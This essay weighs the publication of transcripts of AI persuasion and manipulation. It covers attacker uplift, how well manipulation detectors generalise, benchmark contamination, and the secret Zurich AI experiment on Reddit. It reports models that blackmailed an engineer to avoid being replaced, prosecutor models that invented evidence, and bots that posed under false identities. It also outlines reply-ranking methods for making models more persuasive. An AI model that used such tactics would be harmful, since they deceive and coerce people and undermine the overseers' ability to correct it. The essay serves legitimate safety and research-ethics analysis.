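*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes two ways researchers trained models on records from their own experiments. First, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Persuasion rose by 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how far a reply would move the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasiveness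 of open models by 2.32 points.

The second method used about six times as much data as the first, so the presence of failures was not the only difference between them. Still, copying 9,000 successful examples achieved so little that a reader has no reason to expect much from copying one.

The gain was largest for a model small enough to run on a laptop, which is also where it would worry people most. That model went from moving opinions by about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. On leading commercial models, the same method added only about 0.6 points, or roughly 6 per cent of their usual effect. Most attackers would do better to instruct a leading model than to train a small one. The exceptions are attackers who need to avoid a developer's safeguards or monitoring, for whom labelled conversations could make a small model about 50 per cent more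 persuasive.

The evidence on which data help is not entirely consistent. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found with 835 participants that training on a published collection of arguments made a small open model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. Adding ratings, in the form of comparisons between stronger and weaker arguments, gave no further gain. The study used written texts instead of conversations and far less data, so it doesn't contradict the larger one, but it suggests that removing the ratings would not make a large collection harmless. The worry also applies to studies done without consent, since the Zurich researchers who posted secretly on Reddit used a model trained on winning comments.

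Attackers may not need transcripts of people being persuaded. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used none when they trained small models to play the prosecutor in old criminal cases, with another AI model as the juror. One of the small models raised a sceptical juror's belief in the defendant's guilt by 0.37 before training and by 0.86 after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained models also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one.

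The obvious weakness is that the juror was an AI, and Wei and colleagues did not test their models on people. What persuades a simulated listener may not persuade a person. If it does, withholding human conversations will slow attackers down but not stop them. For now, tens of thousands of real conversations with real results are worth protecting because they are expensive to collect and hard to replace.

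Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and the exact instructions they gave the AI. They withheld the remaining transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because the conversations often contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with results to train a persuasion model. The instructions give an attacker little beyond what a short summary of the earlier research would, but the full set of transcripts could help someone build a model that no one oversees.

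Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about the whole field is useful here, because small releases add up. Matching the 56,283 conversations in the training experiment would take more than 2,300 studies that each published 24 transcripts, but only 15 that each published 4,000, which is about the number of participants in the conspiracy experiments whose conversations Costello and colleagues put online. The team behind each of those 15 studies could truthfully say that its labelled conversations would add little on their own.

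### How many people a publication must reach

Publication could reduce total harm by protecting readers, even if it helps attackers a little. Whether it does depends on how many of the attackers' targets it reaches. The figures that follow are invented, but the method works with any figures.

Suppose an attacker fools 2.0 per cent of targets without a published demonstration and 2.1 per cent with one, and that anyone who sees the demonstration becomes half as susceptible. Out of a million targets, the attacker would fool 20,000 without publication, and 21,000 if the demonstration is published but none of the targets see it. If 95,000 see it, about 1,000 of them are still fooled, along with about 19,000 of the 905,000 who don't. The total is then about 20,000 again, so publication reduces the number of people fooled only if it reaches more than about 9.5 per cent of the targets.

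In general, let *u* be the uplift as a proportion (here 0.05), *s* the proportion by which a reader's susceptibility falls (here 0.5) and *r* the share of targets reached. Publication multiplies the average rate of success by (1 + *u*)(1 − *rs*). It breaks even when this product equals 1, which gives

*r* = *u* / ((1 + *u*) × *s*)

The original 2 per cent cancels out of the formula, so only the proportional uplift matters. A rise of just a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, would be an uplift of 50 per cent, and the publication would have to reach two thirds of all targets to offset it.

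The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Share of targets the publication must reach |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 9.5% |
| Uplift of 1% instead of 5% | 2.0% |
| Uplift of 27%, the gain from the best prompt | 43% |
| Uplift of 50%, the gain for a small private model | 67% |
| Readers become 25% less susceptible instead of 50% | 19% |
| Readers become 10% less susceptible | 48% |
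| Readers become 5% less susceptible | 95% |
| Attackers also make 10% more attempts | 27% |

Doubling the uplift has almost the same effect as halving the protection, so the result depends most on whichever estimate could be further from the truth. For a single transcript, that is the protection. The experts' failure to learn much from the AI suggests that an uplift of 5 per cent is, if anything, too high. Orchinik and Rand got a 50 per cent fall in susceptibility, but from a warning given just before the conversation. If people have to remember the lesson and notice only one manipulative message in ten, the fall may be closer to 5 per cent. The publication would then have to reach nearly everyone for the benefit to outweigh the harm. If the protection is below about 4.8 per cent, publication would do more harm than good even if it reached everyone. If transcripts make readers overconfident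 enough to be easier to manipulate, no amount of reach would help.

One reason to expect a low figure is that readers forget. If a publication halves its readers' susceptibility for two months and attackers use it for a year, the average protection is about 8 per cent, and the publication has to reach 57 per cent of targets. Attackers don't forget a prompt they have saved, but their advantage also shrinks. Each new generation of models may do without help what the publication taught, so a transcript that helped attackers two years ago may not help them today.

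In a country with 50 million adults, 9.5 per cent is nearly 4.8 million people. Roozenbeek's team reached more people than that with short YouTube advertisements, which didn't need to include a real manipulation. At five cents a view, reaching 4.8 million people would cost about $240,000. The appendix of a research paper will reach far fewer.

The people who read about AI manipulation are probably not a random sample of the people attackers target. If readers were half as likely as the average target to be fooled, protecting them would be worth half as much, and the share of targets that publication must reach would rise from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Reaching enough people is much easier when the targets are a small group that testers can identify. If they are 2,000 people who supervise AI systems, 9.5 per cent is only 190 people, and a briefing could reach all 2,000.

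Extra attempts are harder to judge. In the table, 10 per cent more attempts cause more damage than the original 5 per cent uplift, because each additional attempt is a complete attack, while the uplift only improves existing ones. The idea hazard enters the calculation through these extra attempts, and it applies to announcing only the outcome as much as to publishing a full transcript. No study seems to have measured whether reports of successful AI manipulation prompt more people to try it. The effect may be small for fraudsters, who need little encouragement, but it could be larger for manipulation that few people have thought of attempting, such as persuading an AI company's own safety staff.

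If the uplift is zero, the break-even reach is also zero, and any protection is a gain. Many transcripts of AI persuasion are probably close to this case, because they show arguments that the same model would give anyone who asked. The calculation also includes only people who see the publication, although a detector or a safer model built from it could protect many others.

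## Whether defences built on published examples work on new ones

Detectors can protect people who have never read a transcript of AI manipulation, and so can safety training that teaches models not to manipulate people. Both usually need examples, which is a good reason to publish some. But a defence can overfit, meaning that it fits the published examples so closely that it misses other kinds of manipulation. This can happen to detectors, safety training and the rules institutions give their staff, though the evidence is much better for the first two.

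### A detector that knows two tactics

Suppose testers publish 1,000 conversations. In half of them an AI is honest, and in the other half it manipulates the user with either false urgency or guilt. A company trains a detector on 800 of the conversations and tests it on the remaining 200. The detector catches 90 of the 100 manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 10 of the 100 honest ones, so it is right 90 per cent of the time.

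The company then tries the detector on 100 conversations in which the AI makes false promises and another 100 honest ones. The detector has mostly learned to look for mentions of deadlines and disappointed friends. It catches 15 of the manipulative conversations and again flags 10 honest ones, so it is right 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The first test did not reveal this because the held-out conversations used the same two tactics as the training conversations. Training the detector only on urgency and testing it on guilt would have revealed the problem.

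An overfitted detector can still be worth having. If a third of real attacks used false promises, this one would catch 65 per cent of all attacks. It could do harm if having it made people less careful, just as a reader who can answer one transcript may feel safe from the next. But if people resisted 30 per cent of attacks unaided, and only 10 per cent of those the detector let through, they would still be better off with it unless more than about 90 per cent of attacks used the new tactic. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a detector has to fail very badly to be worse than no detector.

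### How detectors do on unfamiliar material

In the closest real test, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play customer-service assistants with a hidden goal, such as getting an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. In each message the customer mentioned being distressed, being short of money, knowing little about the subject or having nobody to ask. Some replies argued for the company's option on its merits, while others exploited what the customer had disclosed. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell the two kinds of reply apart, leaving one of the four vulnerabilities out of the training data, and then tested the detectors on the one they had left out.

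Three other projects made similar comparisons. Loconte, Festor and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 models built to detect human lies from text (*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, 2026). Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues trained a small language model to sort messages into scam, clean and uncertain, then ran it on a security company's own data (*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, 2026). Kaur, Horáček and colleagues built a system that investigates suspicious websites and tested it on five kinds of scam absent from its training (*ReDence*, 2026).

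| Detector | Familiar material | Unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of customers (Jiang and colleagues) | 84.0% | 73.0% on a new vulnerability |
| Lies in text (Loconte and colleagues) | 81.1% | 76.4% on another dataset |
| Scam messages (Topcuoglu and colleagues) | 59.0% | 39.3% on company data |
| Scam websites (Kaur and colleagues) | 96% on all twelve kinds | 95% on the five new kinds |

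The first row shows the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen exploitative reply above a randomly chosen non-exploitative one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The other rows show the share of correct answers. About 52 per cent of the company's messages were scams, so calling every message a scam would have scored higher than the detector's 39.3 per cent.

The average loss for lie detectors is under five points, which is less than opponents of publication might expect. But Loconte and colleagues cite detectors that could recognise insincere opinions and did no better than chance on false statements of intention. In *DecepGPT* (2026), a basic detector trained on two collections of videos averaged 52 per cent on a third, and the best version reached 60. Researchers had tested only 24 per cent of the 6,136 models in the full review on independent data. Testing on a held-out part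 of the same dataset gave slightly higher accuracy than cross-validation, so it did not reveal the loss on new data.

When many studies use the same dataset, a flaw in it can affect all their results. About a quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid workers wrote the fakes. A detector can do well on these by learning how paid workers write. Published transcripts could have the same flaw if, for example, every manipulative conversation came from one model and every honest one from another.

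How much worse a detector performs on new examples depends on what is new about them. Jiang and colleagues' detectors scored only 1.4 points lower on a family of models they had never seen, but 11 points lower on a new type of customer vulnerability, probably because tactics varied with the customer's weakness. The assistants offered distressed customers emotional relief, told those short of money that the purchase was really a saving, and flattered those who knew little. *PP3D* (2025) reports a detector that caught at least 99 per cent of manipulative web pages from campaigns it had not seen, but the campaigns belonged to familiar types such as fake software downloads. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect detection of a model's lies on new subjects, although all the lies followed one template. A claim that a detector "generalises" therefore means little unless it specifies whether the topic, the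 model or the tactic was new.

The scam-website system did best because it relies less on surface features. It looks up the claimed company, checks telephone numbers and tries the buttons. An older detector that used a fixed list of features caught 82 per cent of fraudulent shops but only 18 per cent of sweepstakes scams. Checking facts should work against a chatbot that invents evidence, whatever its style, but it won't help much against one that exploits guilt, because there may be no false claim to check.

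### Training a model on the test

Developers can also train the model to behave better, but Anthropic has published unusually clear evidence of how this training can overfit. In 2025 the company described tests in which models, acting on their own in fictional workplaces, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, but training against either poses much the same difficulty.

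In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Claude to write thousands of scenarios resembling three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the training responses also discussed why the bad option was wrong, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

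Training on scenarios like the tests almost eliminated misbehaviour on those tests, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

Training on a very different set of examples generalised better to new situations. In these examples, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice did as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audits. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. The rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

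Anthropic had already used test-like scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it supports the same conclusion.

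Published transcripts labelled "don't do this" are poor training material on their own. Explanations of what was wrong in each one would probably be more useful than extra transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues also didn't need anyone else's transcripts, because once they knew how the tests worked, they could have a model write new scenarios. However, they consider it sensible to train directly on the problem when the fault is narrow, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards).

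The audits make it less likely that the model had learned only to recognise the original three. They can't fully rule out that the advice merely taught the model to notice when someone was testing its ethics, since the audits are tests too.

### Rules and staff training

Institutions' defences, like those in software, can be too specific to past attacks. A bank that learns of a gift card fraud may tell its staff to question anyone buying gift cards, but this rule will not stop a fraud that doesn't involve them.

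Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern among the companies that host websites. Their system identified 4,042 new scam sites in October 2026. Of the sites designed to steal passwords, 35 per cent were already offline, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Browser warnings showed a similar gap: 61 per cent of the password-stealing sites were flagged by at least one of four common tools, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. Automated defences have concentrated on password theft for years, but familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because password theft may also be easier to prove than a fake job offer.

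There is less evidence on staff. Employees rarely read the lessons in the phishing training that failed in field tests, so they can't have overfitted to them much. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites research in which people who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible to AI-written phishing, even after awareness training. But these people may have been easier to fool from the start. Neither result shows that staff learn old tricks too narrowly to recognise new ones.

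Some rules avoid the problem because nobody has to recognise a tactic. If two people must approve a large payment, a manipulator has to persuade both, whatever the method. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. An auditor could then look up the goal instead of guessing it from the conversation. Such rules need evidence that people give in to manipulation, but outcomes or statistics can provide it, with little need for transcripts.

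### When the test gets into the training data

Developers train models on text from across the internet, so a published test may end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to measure. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copies of the test, blog posts about it, teaching materials and translations. Removing exact copies therefore isn't enough. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even tests with restricted access can enter training data when people copy them into other datasets or train one model on another's output.

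Contamination can raise scores a good deal. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on the questions from six benchmarks, repeated three times and mixed with other material, averaged 53.3 per cent, against 42.5 for the same model trained on clean data. A test can also lose its value without anyone cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that when everyone works to improve on one popular benchmark, they gradually select the methods that suit it.

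A model that has read about a manipulation test might behave well in it and nowhere else, either because it recognises the test or because it has learned the right answer for that one case. Its score would then make it look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail tests. Later models may have read about those tests.

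Tests that measure how far a chatbot shifts volunteers' opinions are partly protected against memorisation, because the score depends on the volunteers, who haven't memorised the published examples. The model could still recognise the test and manipulate less than it otherwise would.

Training on thousands of published conversations in which an AI successfully manipulates someone might also make new models behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that their models misbehaved partly because the training data contained so much science fiction about misbehaving AIs. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. Nobody seems to have tested whether transcripts of manipulation have the opposite effect, and a few would make little difference among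 so much other training data. Still, the possibility is a reason to publish large collections in a form that developers can easily exclude from training.

### Public design and private content

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose publishing a test's design and keeping its content private. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules.

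Truong and colleagues base their proposal on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, but keeps the live questions secret. The American government's tests of face recognition work in a similar way. An AI test is harder to protect than an exam, because the tester has to send each question to the company that runs the model, and the company could keep it. Truong and colleagues therefore want testers to keep replacing the questions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many benchmarks already take a milder approach, publishing one set of questions for developers to experiment with and holding back another.

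For manipulation, the public part would include the definition, how volunteers were recruited and the evidence that the measure works, while the scenarios, prompts and transcripts would stay private. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rules as content, but I would make them public. People disagree about where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so outsiders could not tell what a score meant if the rules were secret.

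Keeping test content private makes mistakes harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute read 6,390 transcripts of AI agents attempting cyber security tasks and found that one model had refused the task in about 30 per cent of its attempts. The success rate counted these refusals as failures, so an outsider who saw only that rate would have underestimated what the model could do. The same fault in a manipulation test would make a model that declined to manipulate look like one that tried and failed. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI tools to search transcripts for signs that a model has cheated. Such tools can be shared more freely than the transcripts, but whoever uses them still needs access to the transcripts.

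Secrecy also raises suspicion about funding. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes the case of FrontierMath, a hidden set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created it, did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until after OpenAI had announced its results. Because the problems were hidden, outsiders had little chance of finding the errors that an internal review later found in some of them.

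Some researchers would rather publish everything and keep adding new questions. That could work for mathematics, where new problems are fairly cheap to produce, but a manipulation test with a thousand paid volunteers is expensive to replace every few months.

### The case for more examples

Supporters of release can reply that a defence with no examples is usually worse than one that has overfitted. Jiang and colleagues asked ordinary language models to spot exploitative replies without training them on examples, and the best averaged 62 per cent accuracy. Detectors trained on examples reached 79 per cent from the reply alone and 83 per cent when they also saw the customer's message. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* could label an AI's tactics for its users only because the AI disclosed its plan. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics independently, their results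 matched the plan barely more often than chance.

General models can sometimes detect new examples without special training. A large general model was right 60 per cent of the time on the company data that the small scam detector failed on, about as often as on the public data. Perhaps general models have learned about scams from the many discussions of them online, but have seen fewer examples of the subtle exploitation of a customer's worries.

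Detectors need many examples to work well, so two dozen published transcripts would not be enough. When the detectors in the customer-service study were trained on 824 replies instead of more than 5,000, they scored between 60 and 66 per cent on the ranking measure, even on familiar vulnerabilities.

The variety of examples matters even more, and this is the best evidence for the supporters of publication. Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect whether a sales push came from the company's hidden instructions or from the model itself. Their detectors scored 95 per cent when the assistant pursued its goal openly, but only 53 to 61 per cent when it was instructed to conceal the goal. Training on a mixture of instruction styles, with no more examples in total, raised the score on unfamiliar models from 53 to 84 per cent. The detectors still scored about 82 per cent when the training mixture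 left out the style being tested but included two other kinds of concealment, so they had learned something about concealment in general, which is what publishing varied examples is meant to achieve.

Careful labels may also help defences work on new examples. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a model trained to distinguish six ways of handling information in conversation became better at judging whether people in courtroom videos were lying, although its training examples were quite different and included no courtrooms. It judged 75 of 121 videos correctly, up from 64, which is a small gain on a small test.

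More varied training data doesn't always help. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained several models on the same three collections of emails and tested them on the same mixture. One scored 0.91 out of 1 and another 0.66, so some models evidently make poor use of varied data.

Opponents can also point out that defenders may not need published conversations, since both Jiang's and Kutasov's teams generated their own. This reply is strong, but only where a model can produce realistic examples. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a detector trained on real manipulative dialogues did better on artificial dialogues than on other real ones, which suggests that the artificial ones were easier. Adding artificial dialogues to its training barely changed how well it ranked the real ones. Records of real people giving in to manipulation are probably the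 hardest to replace, but testers can share them with defenders without publishing them.

The supporters are right about training data when the tactic is narrow and recurs, or when the release is large, varied and well explained. The opponents are right about small releases of a single type, and right that tests lose their value once developers can train on them. Testers could address both concerns by dividing their material by tactic. With eight known tactics, they could publish examples of six and keep two for testing, then release those two when they have collected new ones. Defenders would have to wait for some of the examples, but a good score on the hidden tactics would be evidence that a defence works on tactics it was not trained on.

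## The people and organisations that publication exposes

Releasing a demonstration also affects the person in the transcript and whoever ran the test. In 2025, two voluntary disclosures harmed the people who made them. That spring, researchers linked to the University of Zurich admitted that they had secretly used AI to change Reddit users' minds, and under pressure they gave up publishing the results. A few weeks later, Anthropic reported that its model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test, and many people took this as a reason to distrust the company.

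### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The forum forbids bots and undisclosed AI-written comments.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers had AI-run accounts reply to posts there without telling anyone. According to their anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software selected posts that needed no knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers said one of them had checked every comment for harmful content.

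| Condition | What the models had | Replies that earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | the post and a profile of its author | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic | the post alone | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| Community-aligned | the post, plus training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | – | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the table covers only 478 because the researchers left out deleted posts. The model trained on successful comments did worst of the three, which fits the other evidence that imitating successful examples helps an attacker little. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because that condition used only a version of GPT-4o, while the other two used models from three companies.

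A model built the profiles by reading each poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessing their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. Profiling was among the most invasive parts of the experiment, and it seems to have achieved very little. Personalised replies did 1.2 points better than generic ones, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way if the three conditions were about equal in size.

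The accounts also used false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent included a claim to a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnic group or an experience. Besides the rape victim and the trauma counsellor, the identities included a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter and, according to The Decoder, a former surrogate mother who argued against banning paid surrogacy. The comparison with human users is therefore less impressive than it looks, because most people on the forum presumably argued from their own lives, while the AI could invent whichever life suited the argument.

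### The fight over publication

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to tell the members about it. According to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), the moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, and the researchers refused. After more than a month of argument, the moderators themselves told the members on 26 April.

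The moderators opposed publication mainly because they wanted to deter similar experiments. They said in their announcement that publishing "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers", as quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Academics build careers on publications, so a paper would show other researchers that ignoring a community's rules could help their careers. The moderators also doubted that the experiment was necessary, since OpenAI had already tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

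The researchers replied that people who know they are in a study behave differently from people who don't know anyone is trying to persuade them, and that a malicious actor would not ask for consent. The university partly agreed. Its ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings. It added that it had no power to block publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

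The researchers had a point about realism, since a person publicly changing their mind shows more than OpenAI's testers rating arguments. But people come to r/changemyview to hear the other side and reward whoever supplies it, so they are a poor guide to how the public would respond to a covert campaign. Kalla later found that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot had almost no effect. The participants in that experiment had enrolled, which suggests that researchers can study covert persuasion without targeting strangers on a forum.

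The deterrence argument is a good reason to deny the researchers credit, but not to withhold the finding. If another team reported the same finding, the people who broke the rules would gain nothing from it. Refusing to publish also deters only people who want academic publications, not companies that never meant to publish. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) condemned the experiment but considered it likely that companies were running many more like it, with even less oversight.

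Neither argument seems to have settled the matter. On 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. By the next day, the university was telling reporters that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. The researchers apologised to the forum and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, promised never to use the data again.

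### What stayed public anyway

The researchers withdrew public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and linked to that instead. Reddit removed the AI's comments, then allowed the moderators to release an archive of them. Engadget reported in *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* that 404 Media had made its own archive. In 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed republished the comments as a labelled dataset.

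Anyone can therefore read what the AI wrote to particular users, but the finished analysis is not available. Someone trying to protect the users would choose nearly the opposite, because each comment was addressed to a real person, while the draft is mostly totals and a description of the method, and the one discussion it reproduces has been reworded. There was still a good reason to release the comments, because people who had argued with these accounts could find out that they had been talking to a machine.

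Withholding the paper also left its numbers unchecked. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7 per cent. The three rates in the draft average 14.6 per cent, which would give only about 70 deltas across 478 posts. The rest may have come from posts that the analysis left out. The lower rate may also have an innocent explanation, since Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the original 34 accounts within two weeks, and hidden comments can't earn deltas. But the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed used spans 1,515 discussions, not 1,061, and a finished paper would have had to explain this too.

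Peer reviewers might also have questioned the draft's suggestion that networks of accounts like these could blend into online communities unnoticed. The researchers wrote that users never suspected the comments were AI-generated, but a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the platform had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

Outsiders also can't learn much about which tactics worked, because the archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment. For example, they can't tell whether the AI lied about its identity more often when it had a profile of the person it was answering. This makes the archive less useful both to attackers and to people trying to understand the manipulation.

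### Consent to the test and consent to publication

Some research would be impossible if participants knew about it beforehand, so ethics committees sometimes waive consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions for doing so:

- The study exposes people only to the sort of risk they face in daily life.
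- No other scientific method could answer the question.
- The likely gain in knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
- The researchers tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

A study of a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission. Hurst thought the AI's claim to be a trauma therapist probably broke the first condition. The Zurich team did not ask the moderators beforehand, and they said they would have refused. The experiment also failed the fourth condition, because a draft reporting the results from members' posts already existed when the members heard about the experiment.

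Hurst admits to judging with hindsight, and says an ethics committee might not have foreseen the false therapist. The university's committee did foresee some of the trouble. When it reviewed the plan in April 2024, it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

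Consent to a test doesn't include consent to publish the conversation. A volunteer may be happy to talk to a persuasive AI for an hour but horrified at strangers reading how they gave in. Someone who never agreed to be tested may, after learning the truth, want the whole exchange published as evidence of what was done to them.

Permission to publish means little if it is given before the conversation, because nobody knows what the participant will say, and a good manipulator gets people to say things they hadn't planned to. Asking afterwards is fairer to the participant but skews the published record towards failed manipulations. This happened in the AI-box games when players agreed to waive the secrecy that spared losers embarrassment. The participant also can't give permission for a partner or boss mentioned in the conversation.

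Posting in public isn't the same as agreeing to appear in a study. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had ethical approval but retracted their paper because it had distressed the community it was about. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9 per cent of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

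### Whether a persuasive conversation can be anonymous

Testers who remove names may still expose people, because a few ordinary facts can identify someone. The Zurich profiles used six age bands, three genders, five ethnic groups and three political positions, which makes 270 combinations. If 3.8 million members were spread evenly across them, each combination would describe about 14,000 people. Adding a city that is home to one member in a thousand would leave about 14. Real people are not spread evenly, so a young white progressive man would be harder to identify than these averages suggest, and an elderly Asian conservative woman would be much easier. An hour-long conversation will usually reveal more than five facts about a person, such as a job, an illness or a divorce.

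Quoting text that is already online can also expose the people who wrote it, because anyone can search for the wording. *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (Reagle, 2022) describes "heavy disguise", in which researchers leave out usernames and reword quotations so that search engines won't find the originals. This is reasonable in a study of what people talk about, but readers of a study of manipulation often need the exact wording, because a paraphrased transcript can't show whether the AI lied, flattered or simply made a good argument.

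Manipulators also use personal details. If an AI persuades a widower by invoking his late wife, an editor can replace her with "a relative", but readers will then wonder why anybody fell for it. Removing the details would make the victim look more foolish and readers more confident that they would have resisted. Conversations about public policy, in which the AI mostly supplies facts, would lose the least from this editing, but they are also the least manipulative.

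Publishing only the AI's comments can still expose the people it was answering. Jaidka and Ahmed did not need approval from an ethics board, on the grounds that the comments were posts by machines and contained no personally identifiable information about humans. But several of the comments they print as examples quote the person the AI was answering, and a reader can use a quoted sentence to find its author. If the author has deleted the post, the AI's reply may be one of the few places where those words survive. The Zurich researchers left deleted posts out of their analysis, but nothing suggests that the moderators left replies to those posts out of the archive.

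Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 of their transcripts, which seems about right. Someone can check 24 conversations line by line and ask the participants about them, but could hardly do that with thousands.

### What happened to the researchers and the university

The moderators and the university both withheld the researchers' names. One of the researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, and asked him to keep the secret for the sake of their family. The threats are as good a reason for anonymity as any participant could have, but they don't justify withholding the results, since the draft was already circulating without names.

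Anonymity also made it hard to establish who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment only afterwards, that no researchers or students from the university were involved while it ran, and that the researchers alone were responsible. This account may well be accurate, but it fits poorly with the formal warning and the earlier defence of the study's "important insights". Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, and she did not yet know whether she would have to investigate the university or the individuals.

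Stopping publication did little for the Reddit users, because their exchanges with the AI were already public. The promise not to use the data again protected them more, since the data presumably included the profiles. The withdrawal helped the researchers and the university more than it helped the users, because they no longer had to defend a paper that had made them notorious. It also gave the moderators the deterrent they wanted.

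### A company that reported its own model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page safety report. In a Fortune column, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) describes the test that drew attention. The testers had the model work at a fictional company, where it read emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When they prompted it to think about the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair. In another test, it reported to the authorities that someone was using it unethically.

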